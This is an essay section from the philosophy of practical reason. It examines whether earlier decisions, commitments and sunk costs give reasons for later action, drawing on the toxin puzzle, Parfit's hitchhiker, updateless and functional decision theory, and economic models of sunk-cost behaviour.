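### Leaving a decision closed

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives a less controversial reason to keep to plans, which is that people have limited time and make mistakes. Verbeek gives the example of someone who decides to attend a conference. She can then work out how to get there, and she needn't consider a faculty meeting scheduled for the same time. If she reconsidered every morning, deciding early would save her no trouble. On Bratman's account, she should not reconsider her decision without a reason,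 such as new information. Verbeek adds that even new information may not be reason enough if she would have to reconsider in a hurry.

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) focuses on resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have. Holton thinks that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as what they want. Once inside the bar, Ulysses may sincerely believe that he should stay. If he reconsiders, he will reach that conclusion, so it may be rational for him not to reconsider. Holton regards strength of will as the ability to keep resolutions in this way, and weakness of will as revising them too readily.

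This doesn't protect every plan against a change of mind. Verbeek describes Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys don't. Mark shouldn't resolve now to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to distrust his older self's judgement. Ulysses does have reason to distrust his later judgement, since he will be deciding at the last minute with his friends calling to him.

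Hume's farmer is more like Mark than like Ulysses. He has plenty of time to think, he has learned nothing new, and the thought of a day in his neighbour's field isn't clouding his judgement. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman later added the condition that, roughly, an agent should resist temptation if he would afterwards be glad to have kept to his plan and would regret having dropped it. Ulysses will probably wish next morning that he had gone home. Gauthier's farmer, if he cares only about himself, will have no regrets in Florida about having stayed at home. So Bratman's condition supports keeping the plan in Ulysses's case but not in the farmer's.

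Another worry is that if deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could make a pointless act reasonable merely by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. John Broome tries to avoid it by saying that a decision creates no reason but requires you either to carry it out or to give it up. If someone is set on world domination and would have to kill 5,000 people to achieve it, his aim doesn't give him a reason to kill anyone, and he ought to give it up.

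Verbeek objects that this leaves Ulysses free to give up his plan as soon as he is inside the bar. He is more sympathetic to Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice. You follow the doctor because she is better placed to judge, and you can follow your earlier self for the same reason, as long as you were better placed then. But Verbeek doesn't think this covers the mother with one treat. Her choice of tails for Jane was arbitrary, but after the toss it gives her a reason to hand the treat to Jane. Broome replied that this is fair because Peter would have had the treat if the coin had landed heads. Verbeek answers that Peter would have had it only because his mother had decided so.

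### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the billionaire will pay you hours before you are due to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

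You can't get the money by planning at midnight to change your mind in the morning, because then you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as getting a hypnotist to implant the intention or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. You would willingly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, yet it seems you can't form a simple intention to drink, even though drinking is well within your power.

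The toxin case is harder than the farmer's because drinking the toxin benefits nobody, whereas the farmer at least saves a harvest if he goes out to help. You have also made no promise, and the billionaire is no worse off if you pour the toxin down the sink.

Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you will have no reason to drink it.

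Gauthier thinks you should drink. If you value the million at 100 and the illness at -1, drinking leaves you with 99, whereas you would have 0 if you had never formed the intention. He asks whether you would let someone strap you to a couch overnight, with a timed device that will release the toxin into your mouth in the morning, if this would convince the billionaire. Most people would do so for a million dollars. He argues that it would be better to decide to drink and avoid the uncomfortable night. McClennen's resolute chooser would also drink. Bratman disagrees, because anyone who doesn't drink will be glad that she didn't.

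Kavka's side can accept that being strapped to the couch would be worth it, since the straps make drinking unavoidable, not reasonable. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that the rationality of the intention doesn't transfer to the drinking. Some try to connect the two by treating the intention as a promise to yourself, but Levy denies that intending something amounts to promising it. Even a real promise to yourself might not help, because you could release yourself from it. Levy also rejects Gauthier's argument, and Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) is largely a critique of how Gauthier and McClennen connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it.

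The main objection to resolute choice is that a good reason to adopt a plan, or to become the kind of person who will carry it out, need not be a reason to carry it out. Derek Parfit gave an extreme example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber can't use them to get the safe opened. It was rational to take the drug, but that doesn't make what the man does under its influence rational.

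Gauthier replies that this separates rational action too far from the agent's aim. A useful belief may still be false, because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on usefulness, but he sees no comparable standard for actions. He thinks it is a mistake to call a way of deliberating rational if it makes your life go worse than another way you could use. He says his opponents are left with the task of "outwitting" their own rationality.

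But Gauthier's account has a similar limit. He says that a rational agent can't sincerely make a threat that would ruin her to carry out, even if making it would almost certainly save her from serious misfortune. So being rational sometimes stops people from forming an intention that would benefit them. If Gauthier can accept that result, Kavka can accept that rational people don't win the million. The objection therefore seems right that the profit from intending to drink doesn't by itself give you a reason to drink. This is less of a problem for Hume's farmer, who gave his word to someone. If Scanlon or Raz is right about promises, the farmer has a reason to go out that doesn't depend on Gauthier's argument.

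### Rationality at a single moment

Some philosophers go further and deny that rationality makes any demands across time. They hold that a person is rational if her choices make sense given what she believes and wants at the time. Brian Hedden calls this view time-slice rationality, and Sarah Moss defends a version of it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, explains part of its appeal. A rule of rationality should be able to guide people, and someone who has forgotten yesterday's plan can't follow a rule that tells her to carry it out. She could follow a rule about the plans she now believes she made, but that rule is about her present state of mind.

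One of Doody's examples is awkward for this view. A game show contestant can put a 50-dollar voucher in a box with a beach holiday or a box with a skiing holiday, and then choose which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there. Moments later she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. On this view, if she thought it more likely than not that she would still prefer the beach, neither choice was a mistake when she made it. But she could have had the skiing holiday and 50 dollars, and most people would think she had been irrational.

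Suppose instead that she always prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise, but nobody knows which prize is in which box. A die roll has given the ranch a 5 in 6 chance of being in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch turns out to be in box A, and she takes it without the voucher. She has again missed 50 dollars she could have had, but nobody would call her irrational.

Doody thinks we judge the first contestant differently because she could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, and everyone would have assumed that things had gone as she planned. In the second game, everyone can see that the contestant lost her bet, whichever box she takes. Doody argues that people want to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves because others prefer to cooperate with people who are predictable and who judge well. They want this even when no one is watching. So by taking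 the skiing holiday, the first contestant may fail to do what best satisfies her present desires, which would be irrational even on the time-slice view.

Doody's explanation also fits some cases of honouring sunk costs. Someone rents a suit to impress her idol at a party, then learns that her idol isn't coming. She may feel some pressure to wear it anyway, since she could plausibly have wanted to dress up all along. Someone who rents a raincoat for a camping trip feels no such pressure when the sun comes out, because nobody would believe she had wanted to wear a raincoat in the sun.

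The explanation seems to get some cases wrong. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If he joined the army, finished his training and then went home, he would have done better to stay with her from the start, but we would be much less inclined to call him irrational. Doody answers that the stakes are far higher than in a game show, that months have passed, and that the decision may have changed what kind of person he is. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Doody admits that the evolutionary part of the account is speculative. Even if it is correct, it gives Gauthier's farmer only a desire to look consistent, which reluctance to do a day's hard work could easily outweigh.

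Sticking to an earlier choice may be better justified when the chooser has no settled preference between her options. Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie defend this idea in *Choices without preferences*. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarises their argument: people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and people stick with a choice they have made to stay consistent and to turn uncertainty into stability.

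Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. Suppose a graduate can't rank a job in law against a job in teaching, and an extra 500 dollars for either job wouldn't make her prefer it. She accepts the law job with a 500-dollar bonus, switches to teaching, and then switches back to law after the bonus has gone. Neither switch went against her preferences, but she has ended up with her original job and 500 dollars less. Sticking to her first choice would have prevented this. The contestant in Hedden's original game show, which Doody adapted, had incomplete preferences like these, and would always leave with the voucher if she kept to the box she had put it in.

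This is a reason to respect an earlier choice, and the graduate has the same reason to stay in law whether she spent a great deal on applications or nothing. Not all of IESE Business School's examples make this point. Apple's Lisa computer failed after its launch in 1983, but its graphical interface went into the Macintosh a year later, so Apple gained an ordinary future benefit from the Lisa. The argument stops applying once one option is clearly better. If a school offers the graduate twice her salary and she now plainly prefers teaching, her preferences have no gap for the earlier choice to fill. The same is true of Gauthier's farmer, who prefers 10 to 7.

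## Choosing the policy one would have committed to in advance

Suppose you are stranded in a desert and will die unless someone drives you to town. The only driver who passes is selfish but good at reading people. He will take you only if he expects you to pay him 1,000 dollars from a cash machine when you arrive. You have no money with you, and nobody can make you pay afterwards. Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit.

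At the cash machine, you lose 1,000 dollars if you pay and nothing if you walk away. Your life no longer depends on what you do. Like Hume's farmer whose corn ripened first, you have already had the benefit, so it is the same for both options and drops out of the comparison.

The result changes if you compare policies, which are rules that fix what you do in every situation you might face. Let V be the value of your life and c the fare, and suppose the driver judges people correctly with probability q, whether or not they would pay. Someone who would pay gets V − c if he judges her correctly and dies if he doesn't, so her policy is worth q(V − c). Someone who wouldn't pay survives only if he misjudges her, so hers is worth (1 − q)V. Paying is the better policy when

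q(V − c) > (1 − q)V, or q > V/(2V − c).

If V is 1,000,000 and c is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025, so the driver only has to be right slightly more than half the time. If he is right nine times out of ten, paying is worth 899,100 and not paying is worth 100,000.

A resolute chooser would pay if she had planned to. But a hitchhiker who was too weak to plan could reason that she would have planned to pay, and pay for that reason. This is updateless choice, acting on the policy that was best given one's earlier beliefs, even after learning which situation one is in.

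### Causal decision theory at the cash machine

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Paying the driver now can't cause him to have stopped earlier, so by this standard the agent should keep the money.

Causal decision theorists would still want to bind themselves while they were in the desert. Suppose the driver offers an app that will transfer the fare automatically on arrival, for an extra 50 dollars. Installing it makes him willing to drive, so it is worth 998,950, and a causal decision theorist should install it at once. Without the app, she would be stuck because the driver could see that she wouldn't pay, even though she could see that she would be better off as someone who pays.

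Under evidential decision theory, the main rival, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. This doesn't help here, because at the cash machine she already knows she has survived.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the hitchhiker with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One always contains 1,000 dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million in the other if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. You can see the million and must choose whether to leave the thousand behind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that leaving it is equivalent to paying the driver, yet most people who have considered the boxes would take both. They suspect that paying the driver seems more reasonable because of the thought of dying in the desert or the moral overtones of the story.

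Paying the driver may seem right mostly for moral reasons. The hitchhiker has probably promised the driver that she will pay, and if Scanlon or Raz is right, that promise gives her a reason to do so regardless of which decision theory is correct. This reason doesn't apply in the predictor case, where nobody has made a promise.

### Acting as if bound

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard theories by arguing that they go wrong only for people who can't bind themselves. They used a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple at 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will lose Eden, which she values at 10.

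Taking each piece makes Eve slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with -9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and keep Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that the ability to bind oneself is very useful, and that Eve's misfortune is not a fault in the theory.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this amounts to saying she would be fine in a different situation. The excuse might work if every decision rule led her to disaster, but some don't. He proposes one that tells an agent, roughly, to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. Each policy S gets the score

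Σ p₀(w : S) u₀(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might turn out, p₀(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows S, and u₀(w) is the value she initially gives it. She finds the policy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the situation she is in. The rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how she works out those probabilities.

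Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she needn't have made a plan. Meacham says that the rule doesn't require willpower or foresight either.

Meacham acknowledges that his rule has an awkward result. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but thinks she will probably drink if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. Likewise, Ulysses should go into his friends' bar for one drink, even if he is almost certain to stay until closing time. Someone who follows the rule only some of the time may be worse off than if she had never tried to follow it.

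### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed a similar idea, updateless decision theory, on the online forum LessWrong in 2009. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, also posted there, describes the theory's rule as always maximising expected utility by the agent's original probabilities. Under most theories, an agent revises her probabilities when she learns something and then chooses the best act. An updateless agent compares policies using her original probabilities, and uses what she has learned only to find out which part of the best policy applies.

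An updateless agent, who follows the policy she would have committed to in advance, can still learn, because that policy can depend on what she finds out. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. He objects that she shouldn't order avocado just because it was the better bet beforehand. Abram Demski answered that she wouldn't, since the best policy beforehand was to try both and order whichever she liked. In most decisions, an updateless agent does what an ordinary one would do. They choose differently when what the agent would do in one situation affects how well she does in another, such as when somebody predicts her behavior.

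Functional decision theory focuses on that connection between an agent and whoever predicts her. According to Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), an agent following the theory asks which output of her decision function, the procedure that turns her situation into a choice, would lead to the best outcome. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) illustrates the idea with a calculator. If you predict that the calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display both depend on how addition works, though neither causes the other. Similarly, the driver's forecast and the hitchhiker's choice both depend on how she makes decisions, so when she supposes that her procedure outputs "pay", she must also suppose that he foresaw it.

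Real people rarely know one another in such detail, but they do judge each other's character. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that modelling someone's decision function is much like judging her by her reputation.

A case without any earlier stage shows what functional decision theory adds. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police arrest a woman and her clone, who reason alike and don't care about each other. Each gets five years in prison if both confess, and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Under causal decision theory, the woman should confess, because that shortens her sentence whatever the clone does. She should also confess under the causal version of Meacham's rule, since her policy has no effect on the clone's. Under functional decision theory, she should stay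 silent, because the same procedure produces both choices. Being updateless makes no difference here, because she has learned nothing that she could disregard.

### Paying when nobody promised anything

Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, tests the updateless idea in a case with no promise or rescue. A reliable predictor tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and he asks you for 100 dollars. If it had landed heads, he would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if he had predicted that you would pay him the 100 on tails. You had never heard of him until now and will never see him again.

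Causal and evidential decision theory both say to keep the money. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The predictor needn't be perfect. If he were right only 51 per cent of the time, paying would be worth 2,500 and refusing 2,450.

Following the policy you would have committed to in advance is a little like paying an insurance premium at the end of a year in which your house didn't burn down, even though you never signed a contract. Your only reason to pay is that you would have signed one at the start of the year. Woodford's central bank keeps to a policy it never announced for the same kind of reason.

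Gauthier's test compares keeping to a course of action with never having adopted it, and it separates this case from the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker who pays is alive and 1,000 dollars poorer, and if she had been someone who doesn't pay, she would probably be dead. On tails, the person who pays the mugger is 100 dollars poorer and would have lost nothing had she been someone who refuses. She could pass the test if she had already won on an earlier toss, but if the only toss lands tails, she has just the loss. So one can hold that the hitchhiker should pay without accepting that anyone should pay the mugger.

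### Bomb

MacAskill objects that choosing this way can mean knowingly killing yourself for nothing. In his example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

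Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. People who take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so the policy of taking it saves 100 dollars at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death, a good bet for anyone who values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. But you can already see the bomb in the left box, and MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the one that is best for you.

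Demski replies that the probabilities are part of the problem MacAskill described, and that taking the left box does better by those probabilities. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour and then calling the bet irrational. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while you can still pay 100 dollars and live. Demski has shown that taking the left box was a good policy to have, but MacAskill could agree and still say that you should now take the right box.

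Wei Dai accepted that Bomb raises a difficulty for people. If the simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the person. Someone who cares only about herself would reason that if she is the simulation, her choice won't hurt her, and if she is the person, the left box will kill her. So she would take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its preferences are over whole histories of the world, with no person in them marked as "me". Dai thought human values plausibly include such selfishness.

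The same reasoning supports taking the left box in Bomb and paying the driver in the hitchhiker case. Anyone who would pay the driver but take the right box therefore needs another reason to pay, such as the promise or the benefit she has actually received.

### Whether updateless agents do better

Defenders of functional decision theory often argue that people who follow it end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on the point from which one compares outcomes. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is very good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers usually leave people alone if they would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid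 it. Once the blackmailer has made his demand, people who pay do much better than people who refuse.

People who refuse demands may well do better over a lifetime, since they face fewer of them. Schwarz grants this, and also that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. But even over a lifetime, the result depends on the environment. If someone set out to punish people who follow functional decision theory, it would be better not to follow it.

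He also describes a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows they would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

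Schwarz would rather change what people want than how they choose. Even if they follow causal decision theory, a man too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and a woman who hates breaking her word will pay the driver. Many of Vanberg's students seem to have shared some of her dislike of breaking promises. This doesn't solve every case, since someone who cares only about money will still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz answers that such situations practically never arise.

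A more technical difficulty is that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose something impossible. Her decision function is mathematical, so if its output is "refuse", supposing that its output is "pay" is like supposing that 34 + 42 is 77. As Schwarz points out, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so she can't use the supposition to work out what the driver would do. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for handling such suppositions.

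MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two things are running the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. Whether it is doing the same sums as ours depends on whether the sign means "positive" or "negative" there. Many predictors also don't reproduce anyone's reasoning. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to leave the thousand dollars behind and the English tend to take both boxes. MacAskill thinks functional decision theory would then give the same answer as causal decision theory, although the prediction might be just as accurate.

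Demski considers these unsolved problems and suspects that other theories face them too. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still objects that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations. This objection is weaker against updateless choice in general. In a decision tree with one chooser and known probabilities, like the coin toss, the chooser can score every policy without supposing anything impossible.

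### Whose earlier beliefs

Even then, the chooser needs to know which of her earlier beliefs to use. In counterfactual mugging, if p is her probability for heads, paying is the better policy when 10,000p > 100(1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose she thinks on Monday that heads and tails are equally likely. On Tuesday a friend who glimpsed the coin tells her that it was tails, and her probability for heads falls to half a per cent. On Wednesday the predictor asks her to pay. A policy of paying is worth 4,950 by Monday's beliefs and −49.50 by Tuesday's, so she needs a reason to use Monday's.

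Svensson asked much the same question about "date zero" in monetary policy. Meacham considers three answers. The agent could use the first beliefs she ever had, but he admits that choosing the first seems as arbitrary as choosing the last. She could also use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. He prefers a third answer, ur-priors, which are the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. These don't depend on choosing a particular day, but they are hard to know, and philosophers disagree about whether everyone's would be the same.

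Such policies may also require an agent to keep paying for possibilities she has long known to be false. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) discusses a version of counterfactual mugging in which the requests repeat after a single toss. If every request comes with its own 10,000-dollar prize on heads, agreeing to each has an expected value of 4,950 dollars by her original probabilities. An updateless agent would pay every time, even years after learning that the coin landed tails. According to LessWrong, updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn".

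### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

An earlier self may also have failed to think of something important. Suppose the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine and realises that the driver drained her fuel tank so that he could charge her for the rescue. This hadn't occurred to her in the desert, so she had given it no probability, high or low. If she had thought of it, she might have preferred a policy of never paying such people, because then they would have no reason to strand anyone.

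In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should revise her original probabilities to include it and then re-evaluate her policy. (They were thinking of advanced AI systems that might commit themselves before they had considered enough.) She doesn't revise them when she learns that the coin landed tails, because she had already allowed for tails, so she still pays the mugger. She does revise them when she learns about the fuel tank, because she hadn't considered that possibility.

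This repair seems sensible, since nobody can weigh a possibility she has never conceived of. But at the cash machine she can keep her 1,000 dollars if she finds something her earlier self overlooked, so she has a motive to look for it, and a driver who suspects she will find it may not stop. The distinction between a new possibility and bad news about an old one is also less clear in practice than in the example. If she had once thought vaguely that some drivers are dishonest, the fuel tank could count as either. The proposal also doesn't help with Bomb, where the agent understood every possibility from the start.

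### Commitment without a claim about rational choice

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill thinks causal decision theory can be used to judge people as well as acts. It could then imply that keeping the money is the right act at the cash machine, even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. Parfit drew a similar distinction about the man who takes a drug to resist a robber.

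Elias Schmied goes further in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026). He suggests that defenders of functional decision theory should stop claiming that paying is the rational choice and instead ask people to make one very general commitment. This "great commitment" is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study what the great commitment covers. At the cash machine, someone who has made the commitment can admit that paying is irrational by ordinary standards and pay anyway, out of something like loyalty to her past self. Schmied accepts that she would also have to take the left box in his version of Bomb.

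The proposal makes the hitchhiker's case easier to understand, because a causal decision theorist already agrees that the hitchhiker should bind herself if she can. It may not recommend everything that updateless decision theory does, though. One reader replied to Schmied that a commitment made today would cover only what you learn afterwards. If you already know that the coin landed tails when you first hear of the great commitment, you have nothing to gain by including that toss. Under this limit, the beliefs to use are the ones you have on the day you commit. But the proposal then gives you no reason to act on a commitment you would have made but never did.

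In another comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that causal decision theory is right about which act is rational and functional decision theory is right about which way of making decisions is rational. These cases show that the best procedure doesn't always produce the best act, though people expect it to. He compares this with the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. Gauthier would object that someone at the cash machine can't follow both verdicts, because she either pays or doesn't.

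Schmied doubts that his framing will last, because he thinks a full defence must eventually address deeper questions, such as whether a choice can in some sense determine what has already happened. The framing also assumes that people can commit themselves just by deciding to, which the toxin puzzle makes doubtful. He compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early and then doing so. That may be enough for a 1,000-dollar fare, but he says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep to such a commitment in front of a bomb.

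## Sunk costs as a means of binding oneself and earning trust

Someone who doubts that she can keep a commitment just by deciding to may look for something that will hold her to it. Nozick thought a tendency to honour sunk costs could do this. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he imagines wanting to see many plays and concerts over a year, but knowing that he often won't feel like going out on the night. So he buys the tickets in advance, although he could still get them at the door. Because he won't want to waste the money, he will go more often than if he had waited until each evening to decide.

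Nozick accepted that looking only at future consequences may be the right rule for maximising monetary profit, but he denied that it was a good general principle for making decisions. He wrote that if someone offered us a pill that would stop us from ever honouring sunk costs, we might be unwise to take it.

### What the ticket changes

In Walton's account, Steele replied that buying a ticket early changes the later choice, because the ticket holder no longer has to pay to get in. Suppose a ticket costs 40, and on the night of the concert someone values going at 50 and staying at home at 30. Without a ticket, she would gain only 10 from going after paying for one, so she stays at home. If she already has a ticket, she compares 50 with 30 and goes. Buying early has changed what she does, even though she ignores what she paid. Steele concluded that Nozick's example doesn't depend on counting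 sunk costs and doesn't refute the economists' rule.

This answers only part of the case. Suppose she is so tired that the concert is worth just 20 to her. Under the rule, she should then stay at home even though she has the ticket, and she will go only if avoiding the waste is worth more than 10 to her. Nozick's lethargic evenings sound more like this case.

Steele's effect would be just as strong with a free ticket, while Nozick's requires her to have paid. The Dutch tutorial experiment by Ketel and colleagues comes close to testing this difference, since every student had already signed up and the discounts changed only the price. Higher fees raised attendance only among the students classed as prone to sunk costs. This fits Nozick's claim, which was only about such people, but the subgroup result is weak support.

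Even if the ticket works as Nozick says, buying it may be rational even though using it is not, as with Parfit's drug. Nozick allowed for this when he wrote that, if the tendency to honour sunk costs is irrational, people can still make rational use of it to overcome another irrationality. A defender of the economists' rule could agree, and the disagreement would then be only about what the ticket holder should do on the night.

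Nozick also argues that someone who adopts a principle makes one action stand for many others, so staying at home tonight stands for staying at home all year. If staying in tonight makes her more likely to stay in next month, that is a future consequence, which someone who ignores sunk costs already considers. If tonight only symbolises the other evenings, she has the same reason to go whether she bought the ticket or found it in the street. Neither version of the argument gives her a reason to count the 40 she paid.

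Walton tries to explain the ticket case by treating it as precommitment. On his analysis, a sunk cost argument says that the agent must now choose whether to do something, that she is already precommitted to it by what she did earlier, and that she should therefore do it. He finds this reasonable when Mary buys a treadmill for 2,000 dollars because she expects that owning it will make her exercise. (Ulysses tied to the mast doesn't fit, because he no longer has a choice to make.)

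Walton adds questions for testing such arguments. A doctoral student who is thinking of leaving for law school should ask how close she is to finishing, how likely she is to succeed, and what she really wants to do. If she has lost interest in her subject, Walton thinks she should go to law school. These questions are sensible, but once she has answered them, the years she has already spent give her no further reason to stay. Walton explains well when to stick to a goal, but leaves open whether having paid for a ticket is ever a reason to use it.

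### Love letters to a later self

Nozick took the tendency to honour sunk costs as given. Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, try to explain where it comes from, using a model in which a person's earlier self signals to his later self. The model assumes that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately (present bias) and that they remember what they did better than why they did it.

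One of Hong and Zhao's examples is a man who writes love letters and keeps the drafts. In the first stage of the model, he is already in a relationship and learns the probability θ that it will succeed. He then chooses how much effort to put into letters. The letters don't improve his chances, but writing them is less of a chore if the relationship is promising. By the second stage, he has forgotten θ but still has the drafts. He learns the cost k of continuing the relationship and decides whether to continue. In the third stage, he receives a benefit V if he continued and the relationship succeeds, and nothing otherwise.

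Present bias multiplies everything in the future by a fraction β. At the second date he would pay k at once and receive V later, so he continues if

βθ̂V ≥ k,

where θ̂ is his estimate of θ from the drafts. At the first date both k and V were still in the future, so β reduced them equally, and he wanted his later self to continue whenever θV ≥ k. His later self therefore gives up too easily.

Suppose V is 100, β is ½, and k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Let θ be 0.8 for a promising relationship and 0.4 for an unpromising one. A later self who knows the relationship is promising will accept a k of up to 40, although the earlier self would have wanted him to accept up to 80. If he knows it is unpromising, he will accept up to 20, although the earlier self would have wanted 40. So a man in an unpromising relationship would like his later self to think it promising, because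 the later self would then accept up to 40, as the earlier self wants.

That mistake would be worth 1 to him. It matters only when k is between 20 and 40, which happens a fifth of the time. In those cases he would gain 10 on average by continuing, and β halves the result. A man in a promising relationship would gain 50 on average in those cases, so by the same calculation being believed is worth 5 to him.

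A man in an unpromising relationship gains nothing by writing a stack of letters that would take him 1 unit of effort. The same letters are easier to write in a promising relationship, so a man there spends less than 1 unit to get something worth 5. In the outcome that Hong and Zhao single out, the man in the promising relationship writes the letters and the other man writes none. A later self who finds the letters continues 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one who finds nothing. When θ can take any value within a range, the chance of continuing rises steadily with the effort already spent.

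Without present bias, this reason for writing letters disappears, because the two selves want the same thing and neither has a motive to mislead the other. Hong and Zhao assume a bias so severe that even an overoptimistic later self never continues when his earlier self would have wanted him to stop. They and W. Huang later published an extended version, *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2018), which also covers milder bias. There, sunk costs help the earlier and later selves coordinate. The extended version includes a laboratory experiment whose results are consistent with the theory.

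Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely had reached a similar result in 2011 without assuming present bias. In their model, a person forgets how valuable a project seemed but remembers what it cost to start. He takes a high starting cost as a sign that he must have expected a lot from the project, which encourages him to finish it. Hong and Zhao note that a high starting cost can also discourage him, if he takes it as a sign that finishing will be expensive too.

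The man in these models never breaks the sunk cost rule. He uses the drafts as evidence of how good the relationship once looked, and he wouldn't need them if he had recorded θ in a diary he trusted. The models explain why people might behave as if they honoured sunk costs, but they don't show that a past expense is a reason in itself. They also assume that he remembers his letters but forgets how things stood when he wrote them. That is believable over ten years of marriage, but less so over the few weeks between buying a ticket and going to the concert.

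### A supplier who wants her money back

Caring about sunk costs may also protect people from one another. *Caring About Sunk Costs* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2003) applies this idea to the hold-up problem, in which a buyer waits until his supplier has paid for a special tool and then cuts the price. In the paper's model of simple team production, caring about sunk costs can lead people to invest efficiently, and the paper's solution is the only efficient one if the environment is complex enough.

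The supplier who spent 40 on a tool accepted 30 for a part worth 100 to the buyer because refusing would have left her with nothing. If accepting less than she had spent made her feel an injury as bad as losing 45, accepting 30 would be worth −15 to her, and she would refuse. A buyer who knew this would have to offer at least 40 or go without the part. Any price between 40 and 100 would make the tool worth building and leave the buyer better off too.

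She loses nothing by her attitude in this example, because the buyer never makes the offer that would provoke her. Her attitude works like a threat, but unlike Gauthier's rational agent, she can make the threat sincerely, because she prefers to refuse once she counts the injury.

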